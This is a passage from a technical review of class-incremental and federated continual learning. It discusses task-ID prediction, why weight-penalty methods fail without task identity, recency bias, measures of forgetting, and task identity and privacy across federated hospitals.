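Kim and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a task's detector scores a random image from its own task above one from another task. They applied ODIN, a technique that rescales a network's outputs and slightly alters its inputs at test time, to nine trained methods on the ten-task CIFAR-100 benchmark. In eight of the nine, AUC and class-incremental accuracy rose or fell together. For DER++, a replay method, AUC rose from 86.0% to 88.2% and accuracy from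 53.7% to 55.3%. Most of the changes were small, so this is modest evidence that the two are linked.

The exception was Learning without Forgetting, whose AUC fell by 1.2 points while its accuracy rose by 6.6. The paper attributes this to the method's strong bias towards recent tasks, which ODIN's rescaling happened to correct. AUC doesn't measure such a bias because it compares the scores one detector gives to different images, whereas the final prediction is made by comparing scores across tasks.

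Another experiment replaced the training of each task with CSI, a stronger detection method that uses rotated copies of the training images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers combined it with HAT and with the subnetwork method of Wortsman and colleagues, neither of which stores old images. Results for CIFAR-100 in ten tasks were:

| Method | AUC | Accuracy with task identity (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
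|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | 88.3 | 86.2 | 45.3 |
| HAT | 77.7 | 84.0 | 41.1 |
| HAT with CSI | 84.5 | 92.0 | 63.3 |
| Subnetworks | 79.2 | 87.9 | 44.6 |
| Subnetworks with CSI | 86.8 | 93.0 | 65.1 |

Both combinations beat DER++, the best replay method on this benchmark, by about ten points, and by at least 20 on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks. CSI also raised within-task accuracy, so the gains don't come from detection alone. For HAT, the gap between task-incremental and class-incremental accuracy narrowed from 42.9 to 28.7 points.

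Scores that aren't comparable across tasks remained a problem. On Split MNIST, subnetworks with CSI reached 80.7%, while several replay methods exceeded 95%. Kim and colleagues also multiplied each task's scores by one constant and added another, fitting both on a few stored images. This raised HAT with CSI from 94.4% to 96.9% on Split MNIST, and from 45.7% to 51.7% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 photo classes, split into five tasks. This rescaling doesn't change the order of scores within a task, so it can't affect accuracy when the task identity is given.

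A cleaner test holds within-task prediction fixed. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, combined HAT and a pretrained network with 20 detection methods on five benchmarks. Twelve of the methods only compute a score after training, so they share the same trained network and have the same average accuracy, 93.0%, when given the task identity. Without it, their average accuracy ranged from 40.5% to 72.1%, and only the detector differed. Across all 20 methods, the correlation between AUC and class-incremental accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.98 on each benchmark, and each extra point of AUC was associated with 1.5 to 3.4 more points of accuracy. This is strong evidence that task-ID prediction was the bottleneck for these models.

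Lin and colleagues also argue that general-purpose detectors are not ideal for the job, because they measure only how typical an input is of one task. Suppose task A's inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other tasks' inputs follow one with mean 0 and variance 0.01. The value 0 is more typical of task A than 1 is, but 0 is ten times as likely under the other tasks as under task A, while 1 is practically impossible under the other tasks. The better criterion is the ratio of an input's likelihood under task A to its likelihood under the other tasks. A general-purpose detector can't compute this ratio, because the alternatives to task A could be anything, but a class-incremental model that keeps some old images can estimate it. A method built on this ratio averaged 76.2% on the same benchmarks, where joint training reached 81.3%.

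Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, inferred the task without stored images. They trained each task's head only on that task's data and applied out-of-distribution detectors at test time. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, their method matched or beat one that trains its detectors on stored images.

### Testing the premises

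A model can satisfy the theorems without any component that predicts the task. In the cat example, the 0.405 is the sum of the network's probabilities for cat and dog, and the same addition works for any model that gives each class a probability. Most of the results above come from models that predict the class with the highest score across all tasks. Kim and colleagues show that this is a special case of the product, in which the task with the highest score gets a probability of nearly 1.

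Choosing a task first and then a class within it can give a different answer from multiplying the two probabilities. If task 1 has a probability of 0.55 but cat and dog are tied within it, each gets 0.275, whereas a cow with 0.9 inside task 2 gets 0.405. The cow has the highest product, but the two-step method excludes it by choosing task 1. Explicit task predictors have also done worse in practice. The gradient-based method that recognised pixel permutations well reached 50.2% on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks when given one image at a time, while taking the highest score from the same subnetworks reached 62.6%.

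Assuming that tasks have disjoint inputs is stronger than assuming that they have disjoint label sets. A photograph of a cat beside a cow belongs to both $X_1$ and $X_2$, although the label sets share no class. If the dataset labels it "cat", the theory counts the cow detector's acceptance of the image as an error, though the detector is right. The product formula still works if we read it as predicting the label that an annotator chose, since each image has only one. But then the image alone doesn't determine which task it comes from. This is common in chest X-rays, because one patient can have both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. A model that gives a separate yes or no for each finding, like the one in the Stanford simulation, doesn't need to choose a task.

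Classes that return are easier to handle. If one batch contains dogs, cats and tigers, and a later one contains dogs, computers and cars, Kim and colleagues define the second task as computers and cars and treat the later dog data as late data for the first task. This keeps the tasks disjoint, but tasks no longer correspond to time steps.

The theorems also describe a finished model and give no method for training one, a limitation stated in the paper. The sum of losses holds for any set of probabilities, good or bad, so it can't show that a good class-incremental model can be learned. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* that doing well on each task separately does not guarantee doing well on all of them together, even if the model forgets nothing. That guarantee holds if each task's model also learns to detect inputs from outside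 its task, but the bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of tasks when they are weighted equally.

That proof again assumes disjoint inputs and no forgetting. Methods such as HAT nearly eliminate forgetting, which leaves task-ID prediction as the main difficulty. It is difficult because the model never sees classes from different tasks together during training, as Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) point out in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*. *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) applies the two-factor split to models that choose among several trained modules, and finds weaknesses in both factors. Updating or merging modules gradually harms within-task prediction, and choosing a module from pretrained features alone works only to the extent that the pretraining data resemble the new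 data.

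## Why classes never seen together are hard to tell apart

A model that learns cats and dogs first and cows and horses later never trains on a cat and a cow at the same time. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, conclude from this that methods that only protect old weights, such as EWC, cannot guarantee good class-incremental predictions, even if they protect those weights perfectly.

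### The comparison that neither task allows

Take an image $x$ of an old class $i$, and a class $j$ that arrives with the next task. The model can only be right about $x$ if

$$w_i \cdot h(x) > w_j \cdot h(x)$$

The argument follows this inequality through training:

1. During the first task the image $x$ is available, but $w_j$ isn't, because class $j$ hasn't arrived yet.
2. During the second task $w_j$ exists and changes at every step, but $x$ is gone, so training can't compute the right-hand side.
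3. At best, a weight penalty keeps the old classes in the right order among themselves, which says nothing about how an old image scores on class $j$.
4. Training therefore never gets to check the inequality, and if it is false, no gradient corrects it.

These steps prove slightly less than the claim in the paper's abstract that such methods cannot learn to separate classes from different tasks. The inequality can still hold by luck, for example if pretrained features place the new classes far from the old ones, but training provides no way to check whether it holds.

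Lesort (2020), in the doctoral thesis *Continual Learning*, makes the same point geometrically. If the old class is a cloud of points, infinitely many lines leave the whole cloud on one side, and without any points from the other class there is no reason to prefer one line over another. The thesis concludes that a boundary requires data from both classes simultaneously, then adds that a model of the missing data would also do. For example, a method that stores the average feature vector of each class can draw a boundary halfway between two averages, even if the two classes never appeared together. So the argument rules out memories that contain only weights, but not memories that contain something about the inputs.

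It also covers only half of the comparisons between tasks. A *new* image can be compared with an *old* class during the second task, because both the image and the old weight vector are available.

### Four points

Lesort and colleagues illustrate the argument with four points, one per class. Each point is its own feature vector, so there is no backbone to forget. Call the classes A, B, C and D:

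| Task | Class | Point | Weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | B | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | C | (0, −2) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | D | (−3, −2) | (−1, 3) |

The vectors for A and B stay exactly as they were while the model learns C and D. The paper scores the first point against class D, and the same arithmetic gives all the other scores:

| Point | True class | A | B | C | D | Answer with task identity | Answer without |
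|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | A | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | A | D |
| (1, 1) | B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | B | C |
| (0, −2) | C | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | C | A or B (a tie) |
| (−3, −2) | D | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | D | A |

The model classifies all four points correctly with the task identity and misclassifies all four without it, even though no weight from the first task has changed.

The two wrong answers in the lower half of the table are avoidable. They arise because the second task compared C only with D. If training had compared all four classes, the loss would have exposed the problem, since (0, −2) scores higher on A and B than on C. Suppose, then, that the model learns C and D with all four outputs active. Here are two possible results:

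| | Vector for C | Vector for D | Average loss on the task 2 points | Wrong answers without task identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | (1, −2) | (−1, −1) | 0.151 | none |
| Second solution | (4, −2) | (−1, −1) | 0.143 | (1, 1), classified as C |

Both solutions classify the new points correctly among all four classes and leave the vectors for A and B unchanged, but only the first also classifies the old points correctly. The second task's data can't show this difference. The loss is slightly lower for the second solution, so anyone choosing between them on the available data would pick the wrong one.

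### Features that no task needed

The four points show a second difficulty. Their second coordinate is 1 for both points of task 1 and −2 for both points of task 2, so it identifies the task perfectly. But it does not help tell A from B or C from D, and the weight vectors for A and B do not use it.

Lesort and colleagues call this the feature-selection problem. In their example, a model first learns to tell white cats from black cats and then white dogs from black dogs. Colour is enough for both tasks, so the model may never learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Protecting its weights would then only preserve its ability to detect colour. The model can also confuse classes because of a feature they share. If old class $i$ and new class $j$ share a feature that didn't help in the first task but separates $j$ from the other classes in the second, the model learns to treat that feature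 as evidence for $j$. It then starts to classify images of $i$ with that feature as $j$.

To test the argument, Lesort and colleagues trained a small network on three datasets in turn, each with ten classes: handwritten digits, items of clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. When the network was given the task identity, EWC and two related methods clearly beat a network with no protection against forgetting. When it had to choose among all 30 classes, they did almost as badly as the unprotected network. The exception was a version of EWC with a finer importance estimate, which did somewhat better but gave erratic results. Replaying 100 stored images per class worked well in both tests.

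One weakness is that the experiment reused the penalty strengths chosen for the test with the task identity in the test without it, where different strengths might have worked better. The thesis version removes most of this worry. It used the best of eight strengths for each model and averaged over five runs, and the models trained with weight penalties still forgot the first task almost immediately when the task identity was missing. Since shirts and digits look nothing alike, the failure doesn't depend on the tasks being hard to tell apart.

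### Why the newest classes win

In the four-point table the old vectors were frozen. In ordinary training they are not, and the loss moves them in a predictable direction. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the score of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, as derived earlier. If class $k$ is absent from the current data, $y_k$ is 0 for every image, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k > 0, \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\, p_k\, h$$

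Each step lowers the absent class's score on the current image by $\eta\, p_k \lVert h \rVert^2$. The steps get smaller as $p_k$ approaches zero, but none raises the score, because only an image of class $k$ could do that.

As shown earlier, the same step changes the class's score on an old image with features $h'$ by $-\eta\, p_k\, (h \cdot h')$. Many networks end in a layer whose outputs are never negative, so $h \cdot h'$ can't be negative either, and the step lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. If features can have both signs, the step can also raise the score. In the four-point example, a step on (0, −2) would raise the score of (−1, 1) for class A, since the dot product of the two points is −2.

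Most heads also add a constant $b_k$, the *bias*, to each class's score. It falls by $\eta\, p_k$ at each step whatever the features are. Averaged over the training data, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \text{average of } p_k - \text{share of class } k \text{ in the data}$$

so the bias settles only when the model gives class $k$, on average, the probability that matches its share. For an absent class that share is zero.

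The formula also explains why a little replay doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a model learns CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with 450 training images for each new class and 20 stored images for each old one. In the last task, it trains on 4,500 new and 1,800 old images. The ten newest classes make up 71% of the training data but only 10% of the test data, so the head predicts them far too often, which is called *recency bias*.

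Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, observed this in the head alone by freezing a pretrained backbone, which kept the features fixed. After five tasks of two CIFAR-10 classes each, the last two classes had clearly larger weight vectors and biases than the rest. Their remedies include giving all the vectors the same length, and masking, which updates only the vectors of classes in the current batch. Masking is close to the labels trick of Zeno and colleagues described earlier. It stops the downward steps for absent classes, but the result resembles the four-point table: the old vectors are intact but have never been trained against the new ones on old images.

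The errors of actual models fit this account. In *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026), a variant of EWC learned Split MNIST and then chose among all ten digits. It misclassified nearly all images from the first four tasks, mostly as one of the two digits from the last task.

### Accuracy with and without the task identity

The 2022 paper by van de Ven and colleagues gives the most systematic comparison of methods across settings. It used nearly the same network and training schedule for every method. For Split CIFAR-100, the network had five convolutional layers, pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen, followed by two trainable layers of 2,000 units. Each of the ten tasks lasted 5,000 training steps of 256 images, and joint training had the same total number of steps. Methods that replayed stored images kept 100 per class. The figures are averages over 10 runs for Split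 CIFAR-100 and 20 for Split MNIST, each with a new division of the classes into tasks.

| Accuracy (%) | Split MNIST, with identity | Split MNIST, without | Split CIFAR-100, with identity | Split CIFAR-100, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| *Penalties* | | | | |
| EWC | 99.1 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 21.2 | 74.8 | 8.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 25.6 |
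| *Replay* | | | | |
| Generated images | 99.5 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 9.7 |
| Generated features (brain-inspired replay) | 99.6 | 94.4 | 79.1 | 25.8 |
| Stored images | 99.0 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| *Templates* | | | | |
| iCaRL | | 92.5 | | 37.8 |
| Generative classifier | | 93.8 | | 46.8 |
| **Joint training** | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

Synaptic intelligence is a weight penalty like EWC, but it estimates each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards. On Split CIFAR-100 without the task identity, both score about 8%, barely more than training without a penalty. A model that classified every image from the last task correctly and all others incorrectly would score 10%.

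*Template* methods keep a description of each class and choose the class whose description best fits the input. In iCaRL, the template is the average feature vector of the class's stored images. The generative classifier trains a small generative model per class and picks the class whose model makes the input most likely. It came within three points of joint training on Split CIFAR-100 without storing any images, but used up to three times as many parameters as the other methods.

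Van de Ven and colleagues interpret these results as Lesort and colleagues do. Learning to tell 2 from 3 while still telling 0 from 1 doesn't teach a model to tell 1 from 2. Replay provides the missing comparison during training, and templates do so at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues offer this account as a hypothesis, but it fits the table well. It also explains why replay depends on the quality of the replayed data. Generated images worked for digits but were nearly useless for photographs, where the generator represented the old classes too poorly.

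Khademi Nori and Kim tried to formalise the pattern. They split the loss of a classifier with $N$ classes into one term for each pair of classes. With ten tasks of ten classes, there are 4,950 pairs, of which 450 lie within a task. Sequential training minimises only those 450 terms. Their Infeasibility Theorem states that a classifier trained this way isn't optimal even if it forgets nothing. The theorem assumes that the within-task loss and the full loss have different minima, which is most of its conclusion, so it is mainly useful for clearly separating the two kinds of terms. The loss for a generative model of each class has no pairwise terms, and the paper proves that such a model can be optimal.

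They also conjecture that penalty methods can't exceed $100/T$ percent accuracy in class-incremental learning with $T$ tasks, which is 10% for Split CIFAR-100. None did in their experiments, but Learning without Forgetting reached 25.6% in the table above, so the limit doesn't always hold. This is possibly because Learning without Forgetting keeps the old classes' outputs steady on new images instead of only protecting weights, and the new images probably carry some information about old classes.

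Their results also indicate that removing recency bias helps only to a limited extent. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the labels trick raised accuracy from 8.0% to 23.4%, while a generative classifier reached 49.5% and joint training 54.1%. On CIFAR-10, the labels trick raised accuracy only from 18.7% to 19.2%. The generative classifier reached 56.0%, far below the 82.1% of joint training.

### How much of the drop is forgetting

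On Split CIFAR-100, joint training with the task identity reaches 78.8% accuracy, while EWC without the task identity reaches 8.2%. At least three things contribute to this 70.6-point gap, though researchers often describe the whole drop from task-incremental to class-incremental accuracy as forgetting.

Choosing among more classes lowers accuracy even when the classes are not learned in sequence. Joint training's accuracy falls from 78.8% to 49.8% when it must choose among 100 classes instead of 10, so this 29.0-point drop should not be attributed to continual learning methods. On Split MNIST the same difference is only 1.5 points, because digits are easy to tell apart.

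Decisions within each task may also have become worse, which is forgetting in the strict sense. With the task identity, EWC is 2.5 points below joint training and the unprotected network is 17.4 points below. The remaining gap of about 39 points for EWC without the task identity comes from comparisons between tasks. This split is approximate because van de Ven and colleagues trained separate models for the two tests, and training with all outputs active may have damaged within-task decisions more.

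A cleaner measurement uses one network for both tests. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and tested it on images of the old digits:

| | Correct among all ten digits | Assigned to a new digit | Correct among the five old digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0% | 100.0% | 29.8% |
| EWC | 1.3% | 98.7% | 84.4% |
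| Spectral regularisation | 93.5% | 0.0% | 93.5% |

With EWC, the network kept most of what it knew about the old digits, yet it classified almost every old image as a new class. Without EWC, the network forgot the old digits and also classified old images as new classes. The result comes from three runs on an easy dataset, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Spectral regularisation, in the last row, removed the confusion completely. This doesn't contradict Lesort and colleagues, because the method doesn't penalise changes in weights alone. It keeps a small set of old images, records the network's outputs on them, and penalises changes in those outputs along the directions that new training disturbs most. The recorded outputs include the scores of classes that haven't arrived yet. Holding them steady keeps old images from scoring high on new classes, which is the inequality that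 can't be checked with a weight penalty. With separate heads for each task, where that comparison isn't needed, EWC scored 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and spectral regularisation scored at most 86.3%. With a single head, EWC scored 18.7%.

When CIFAR-100 is split into ten tasks, 90 of the 99 wrong answers for any image belong to other tasks, so a model that erred at random would confuse tasks in 90.9% of its errors. *DRDN* (2026) reports nearly the same share, 90.4%, for DyTox, a transformer with a learned component for each task, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems for the paper's conclusion that confusion between tasks is the dominant failure. The 78.3% reported for the paper's own method is more informative, because it shows that confusions between tasks make up a smaller share of the method's errors than they would if the errors were random.

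The usual measure of forgetting has a similar flaw in this setting. It compares a model's accuracy on task 1 when there were ten possible answers with its accuracy when there are 100, and so it counts the longer list as forgetting. Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, proposed an alternative. Let $b_k^t$ be the accuracy of the model after task $t$ on test images from the first $k$ tasks, when it may choose only among the classes of those $k$ tasks. *Cumulative forgetting* is then

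$$f_k^t = \max_{i \le t} b_k^i - b_k^t$$

The cumulative measure of forgetting compares two accuracies computed over the same list of possible classes, so only changes in the model affect it. For a replay method that stored 20 images per class on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, forgetting was 28.8 points by the usual measure and 0.4 by the cumulative one. With two stored images per class, the figures were 81.6 and 4.0 respectively. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of low class-incremental accuracy.

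That conclusion holds for their definition, but the measure misses some errors. Evaluation on the first $k$ tasks excludes all later classes, so an old image that the full model would assign to a new class can still count as correct. The EWC network in the digit experiment would score well by this measure, with 84.4% on the old digits. Low cumulative forgetting therefore shows where the errors lie, but doesn't mean there are few.

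The same paper tried to measure the feature-selection problem. It compared two versions of replay. One trained the backbone to separate all the classes seen so far, and the other trained it only to separate classes within each task. Both then retrained the head alone on a balanced set of stored images from all the classes. The difference between them is thus the value of *cross-task features*, those that separate classes from different tasks:

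| Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | 10 tasks, 20 images per class | 10 tasks, all images | 20 tasks, 20 images per class | 20 tasks, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cross-task features | 40.6 | 66.8 | 34.2 | 67.0 |
| Without | 34.8 | 56.6 | 26.8 | 51.8 |

With all the old data available, cross-task features raised accuracy by about 10 points in ten tasks and 15 in twenty, so they matter more when each task has fewer classes. Replay with 20 stored images per class achieved about half of that gain, but with five, training for cross-task features slightly lowered accuracy. The larger part of the gap to the best result, from 34.8% to 56.6% in ten tasks, remained even without cross-task features. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues attribute it mostly to the features within each task, which improve when the model can learn from many tasks together. The cat-and-dog problem is real, but it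 was a smaller obstacle in these experiments than the example suggests. Both versions compared old and new classes in the head, so these results don't cover the case where that comparison is also missing.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, distinguish *shallow forgetting*, the drop in a network's own accuracy, from *deep forgetting*, the drop in the accuracy of a new linear classifier trained on its frozen features. If shallow forgetting is much larger, the features still contain the information but the head fails to use it. On three image datasets, each split into ten tasks, even a small replay buffer largely prevented deep forgetting. Shallow forgetting shrank much more slowly, and the gap closed only when the buffer held nearly all the old data. The gap was large with a single head and much smaller with one head per task. Networks with pretrained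 backbones showed hardly any deep forgetting.

Lanzillotta and colleagues' explanation resembles the two solutions in the four-point example. A network that trains for a long time on a few stored images maps them to tight clusters around their class averages. Many boundaries separate these clusters perfectly, but the old classes are more spread out than their stored images, so most of those boundaries cut through them. A few old images therefore let the network compare old classes with new ones, but are far from enough to determine the right boundary. To test this explanation, they took a simple statistical classifier and replaced the true averages and spreads of the classes with estimates from the stored images. Each replacement lowered its accuracy. They suggest correcting the distorted estimates directly instead of storing more data.

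Without replay, the average features of old classes soon became indistinguishable, by their measure, from those of classes the network had never seen. This doesn't contradict the accuracy EWC keeps when the task identity is given, because their network had no protection like EWC's.

### When label sets overlap

The argument above assumes that no class appears in two tasks, but Lesort's thesis notes that it still holds for any two classes that never share a task, however much the rest of the label sets overlap. Suppose one task contains cats and dogs, and the next contains dogs and cows. Training never compares cats with cows, so the boundary between them remains unchecked. After a third task with cows and cats, the model has seen every pair together. If it then confuses cats and dogs, it has forgotten something, which a weight penalty can try to prevent.

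The return of an absent class also interrupts the steady decline in its score. Each image of the class raises the score again, because the score's gradient is then $p_k - 1$, which is negative. Lesort, George and Rish argue that forgetting is usually milder when every task contains all the classes, because the head can then adjust the classes' weight vectors to one another.

Even when all the classes are shared, however, a weight penalty isn't always enough. In the domain-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100, where ten output units serve all ten tasks, EWC reached 21.7%, compared with 18.4% for no protection and 46.9% for joint training. The thesis found the same weakness when digits, clothes and Japanese characters shared one set of ten labels. In both experiments a single label covers unrelated things, such as a digit and a type of garment, so the backbone has to learn new features for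 every task, which can disturb the old ones.

A task may also have only one class, as would naturally happen in a hospital when a single new disease appears, such as COVID-19. A softmax over one class always gives it a probability of 1, so the loss within the task is zero and the model learns nothing. Lesort and colleagues point out that a weight penalty then has no new knowledge to protect. The model can learn the new disease only by comparing it with the old ones, and in a federation the patients needed for that comparison may all be at other hospitals.

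## What task identity means when every client has a private stream

With one stream of data, "task 2" refers to a single group of classes. In a federation of hospitals, each hospital has its own stream, so "task 2" can refer to different diseases at different hospitals.

*When Generator Replay Degrades* (2026) gives a formal description of such a federation. In slightly changed notation, there are $T$ shared tasks with disjoint label sets $Y_1, \ldots, Y_T$. Client $c$ meets them in its own order $\pi_c$, so $\pi_c(s)$ is the task that it learns at its step $s$. The client may have data for only some of that task's classes:

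$$\tilde{Y}_{c,s} \subseteq Y_{\pi_c(s)}$$

Here $\tilde{Y}_{c,s}$ is the set of labels that occur in the client's data at that step. The paper assumes that each class occurs in at least one client's data. Clients can differ through *supervision imbalance*, which is essentially label skew within a single task, and through *stage misalignment*, or task-order mismatch, where they learn different tasks at the same time.

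Suppose the shared tasks are pneumonia and tuberculosis (task 1), influenza and COVID-19 (task 2), and sarcoidosis and lung cancer (task 3). Two hospitals, North and South, might meet them like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Task 1: pneumonia, tuberculosis | Task 2: COVID-19 | Task 3: lung cancer |
| South | Task 2: influenza, COVID-19 | Task 3: sarcoidosis, lung cancer | Task 1: tuberculosis |

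"Task identity" can now mean three things:

- The *step number* is a client's own count. Step 2 means COVID-19 at North, but sarcoidosis and lung cancer at South.
- The *shared task* has the same meaning everywhere. Task 2 is influenza and COVID-19, which South meets at step 1 and North at step 2.
- The *label set* is the group of classes itself. For task 2 it contains two diseases at South and only one at North.

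The choice changes what a task-incremental test measures. If North's model receives the label set from North's own data, the only possible answer for task 2 is COVID-19, so the model can't be wrong. If it receives the shared task's label set, it has to choose between COVID-19 and influenza, which North has never trained on.

Assuming that the same step number means the same class at every client can also damage the model. Suppose each hospital adds an output unit whenever it sees a new disease. If North sees pneumonia first and South sees influenza first, their first units stand for different diseases. If those units have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), averaging them equally gives (0.5, 0.5), which gives typical pneumonia features (1, 0) and typical influenza features (0, 1) the same score. The hospitals therefore have to agree on which unit represents which disease.

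Clients may not share a list of tasks. Experiments, including those on FedWeIT, usually give all clients the same tasks in different orders. In *Improving Generalization in Heterogeneous Federated Continual Learning via Spatio-Temporal Gradient Matching*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Pham (2025) instead let clients draw tasks at random from a very large pool, so two clients may have no task in common. They point out that many class-incremental methods add a new head for each task, assuming that all clients meet the same classes. When the classes differ, the clients' heads have different shapes.

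### Who has the identity, and when

During training, a hospital has its own step number and the labels its doctors assign. It has the shared task number only if the federation has agreed in advance which disease belongs to which task. Benchmark designers have a list of these assignments, but hospitals facing a new disease don't.

Labels can also be wrong when annotators give examples of an unknown class the name of a known one, for instance by labelling wolves as dogs. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *FedRNC*, where correctly labelled wolves appear only in a later task or at another client. A hospital that files its first COVID-19 scans under pneumonia would make this mistake and couldn't detect it from its own data. To correct such labels, *FedRNC* has clients upload the average feature vector of each class. Each client then compares its stored examples with the averages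 from the whole federation and relabels any that fit another class better.

During training, the server needs information on when to add output units and how many to add. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning*, write that most existing methods assume the server has both in advance.

North's record of which diseases it studied at each step doesn't show which of them a test patient has. North may still know the task from context, for example if only the tuberculosis clinic orders a certain kind of scan. Otherwise the model has to choose among all classes.

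### Is a new label new to everyone?

When COVID-19 first appears in North's data at step 2, the shared model has already learned to recognize it from South. North can't tell this from its own records, but it needs to know because a new class changes what it does next, such as storing examples of the old classes and keeping a copy of the old model.

GLFC (Global-Local Forgetting Compensation), the method that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2022 with the hospital example at the start, has a test for this. They first reject two simpler signals. An unfamiliar label is not enough, for the reason just given. Falling accuracy is unreliable because the mixture of clients keeps changing. For each new task, GLFC's setting has three groups of clients:

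| Group | Data for the new classes | Stored examples of old classes |
|---|---|---|
| $S_o$ | no | yes |
| $S_b$ | yes | yes |
| $S_n$, newly joined | yes | no |

Dong and colleagues redraw these groups at random in every round. If one round's participants come mostly from $S_o$ and the next round's mostly from $S_n$, the averaged model can lose a lot of accuracy on old diseases. A hospital with the same patients as before would see accuracy drop sharply and might wrongly conclude that its data included a new disease.

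Clients in GLFC's experiments can also receive different classes within the same task. Each client gets a random 60% of a task's classes, so with ten classes per task, two clients working on the same task share 3.6 classes on average. The federation starts with 30 clients, ten more join with each new task, and ten train in each round.

The test that they adopt uses *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. At the start of round $r$, client $c$ runs the new global model on its $n_c$ current training examples and averages the entropy of the predictions:

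$$\bar{H}_c^{\,r} = -\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\log p_k(x_i)$$

If the average has risen by at least 1.2 since the previous round, the client concludes that new classes have arrived:

$$\bar{H}_c^{\,r} - \bar{H}_c^{\,r-1} \ge 1.2$$

Suppose a model has ten classes and uses natural logarithms. If it gives one class a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, the entropy is 0.31. If it divides its probability evenly among five classes, the entropy is 1.61. An increase of 1.30 from the first to the second is enough to trigger the test. When COVID-19 reaches North, a model that South has trained well on the disease would probably still make confident predictions, and North would correctly conclude that the disease isn't new to the federation.

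The test can never be triggered by a model with three classes or fewer, because the entropy over $K$ classes can't exceed $\log K$, which is 1.10 for three classes. Averaging over a client's examples also makes the test miss small groups of new patients. With 100 classes the maximum entropy is 4.61, so at least 26% of the examples would have to be new to trigger the test, even if the model went from certainty to complete uncertainty on them. The test would also miss a gradual rise in entropy, and entropy barely rises if the network is overconfident about unfamiliar images. A new scanner could cause a false alarm.

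The threshold depends on the model too. TRPE, the 2026 method, applies the same test to a pretrained network with a threshold of 0.9. Both papers chose their thresholds empirically, but a real federation would have to set one before it had seen the new classes. TRPE's comparisons gave every competing method the same detector, so the accuracies measure how well the methods learn after the detector has run, not how good the detector is.

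Clients can also keep separate counts of their tasks. *No One Left Behind* (2023), the successor to GLFC, keeps the entropy calculation but gives each selected client its own task index.

### Does a known task cost privacy?

Dong, Liang and colleagues leave out task-incremental learning because they say requiring the task identity "severely compromises the privacy of local clients". They cite only *Hierarchical Decomposition of Prompt-Based Continual Learning* (2023), whose training algorithm has a single learner and no clients or server. In *FedGTEA*, Bidkhori (2025) makes the related claim that class-incremental federations inherently protect task privacy as well as data privacy.

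The argument needs three premises:

1. The task identity reveals something sensitive.
2. It reaches someone who doesn't already have it.
3. Class-incremental methods avoid that disclosure.

A task label is plausibly sensitive, since linking a patient's scan to a group of infectious diseases reveals something about the patient. Whether using the label at prediction time exposes it depends on where the model runs. In federated averaging, clients receive the global model, so a hospital can run it on its own computers. A doctor can then select "task 2" without the label leaving the hospital.

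TRPE itself predicts on the client. It adapts a frozen pretrained network with *prompts*, which are small sets of trained vectors. Each task has one set and a key for finding it. The server sends the prompts, keys and classifiers to the clients. To work out the task index for a test image, the client compares the image's features with the keys. Entering the index by hand would disclose no more than computing it does.

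If the model runs on a remote server, the task identity leaves the hospital, but the image usually does too, and the server could infer the task from the image by the same comparison of keys. The identity would reveal more only if it carried information missing from the image, such as which ward ordered the scan. The second premise therefore holds to some extent for remote prediction and not at all for local prediction.

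There is a more serious concern about training. The 2022 paper objects to telling the central server when and where new classes arrive, because this is sensitive information. A server that learned that one hospital had started to train on a new infectious disease could infer an outbreak. But the objection applies equally to both settings, and the class-incremental methods in question don't avoid such disclosures:

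| Method | What clients send about their classes | What the recipient can learn |
|---|---|---|
| GLFC | One gradient per new class, in the first round after detection | Which classes are new, and when they arrived |
| TRPE | One average feature vector per new class | How many new classes a client has, and when they arrived |
| *When Generator Replay Degrades* | Average, spread and number of examples for each class | Which classes a client holds, and how many examples of each |

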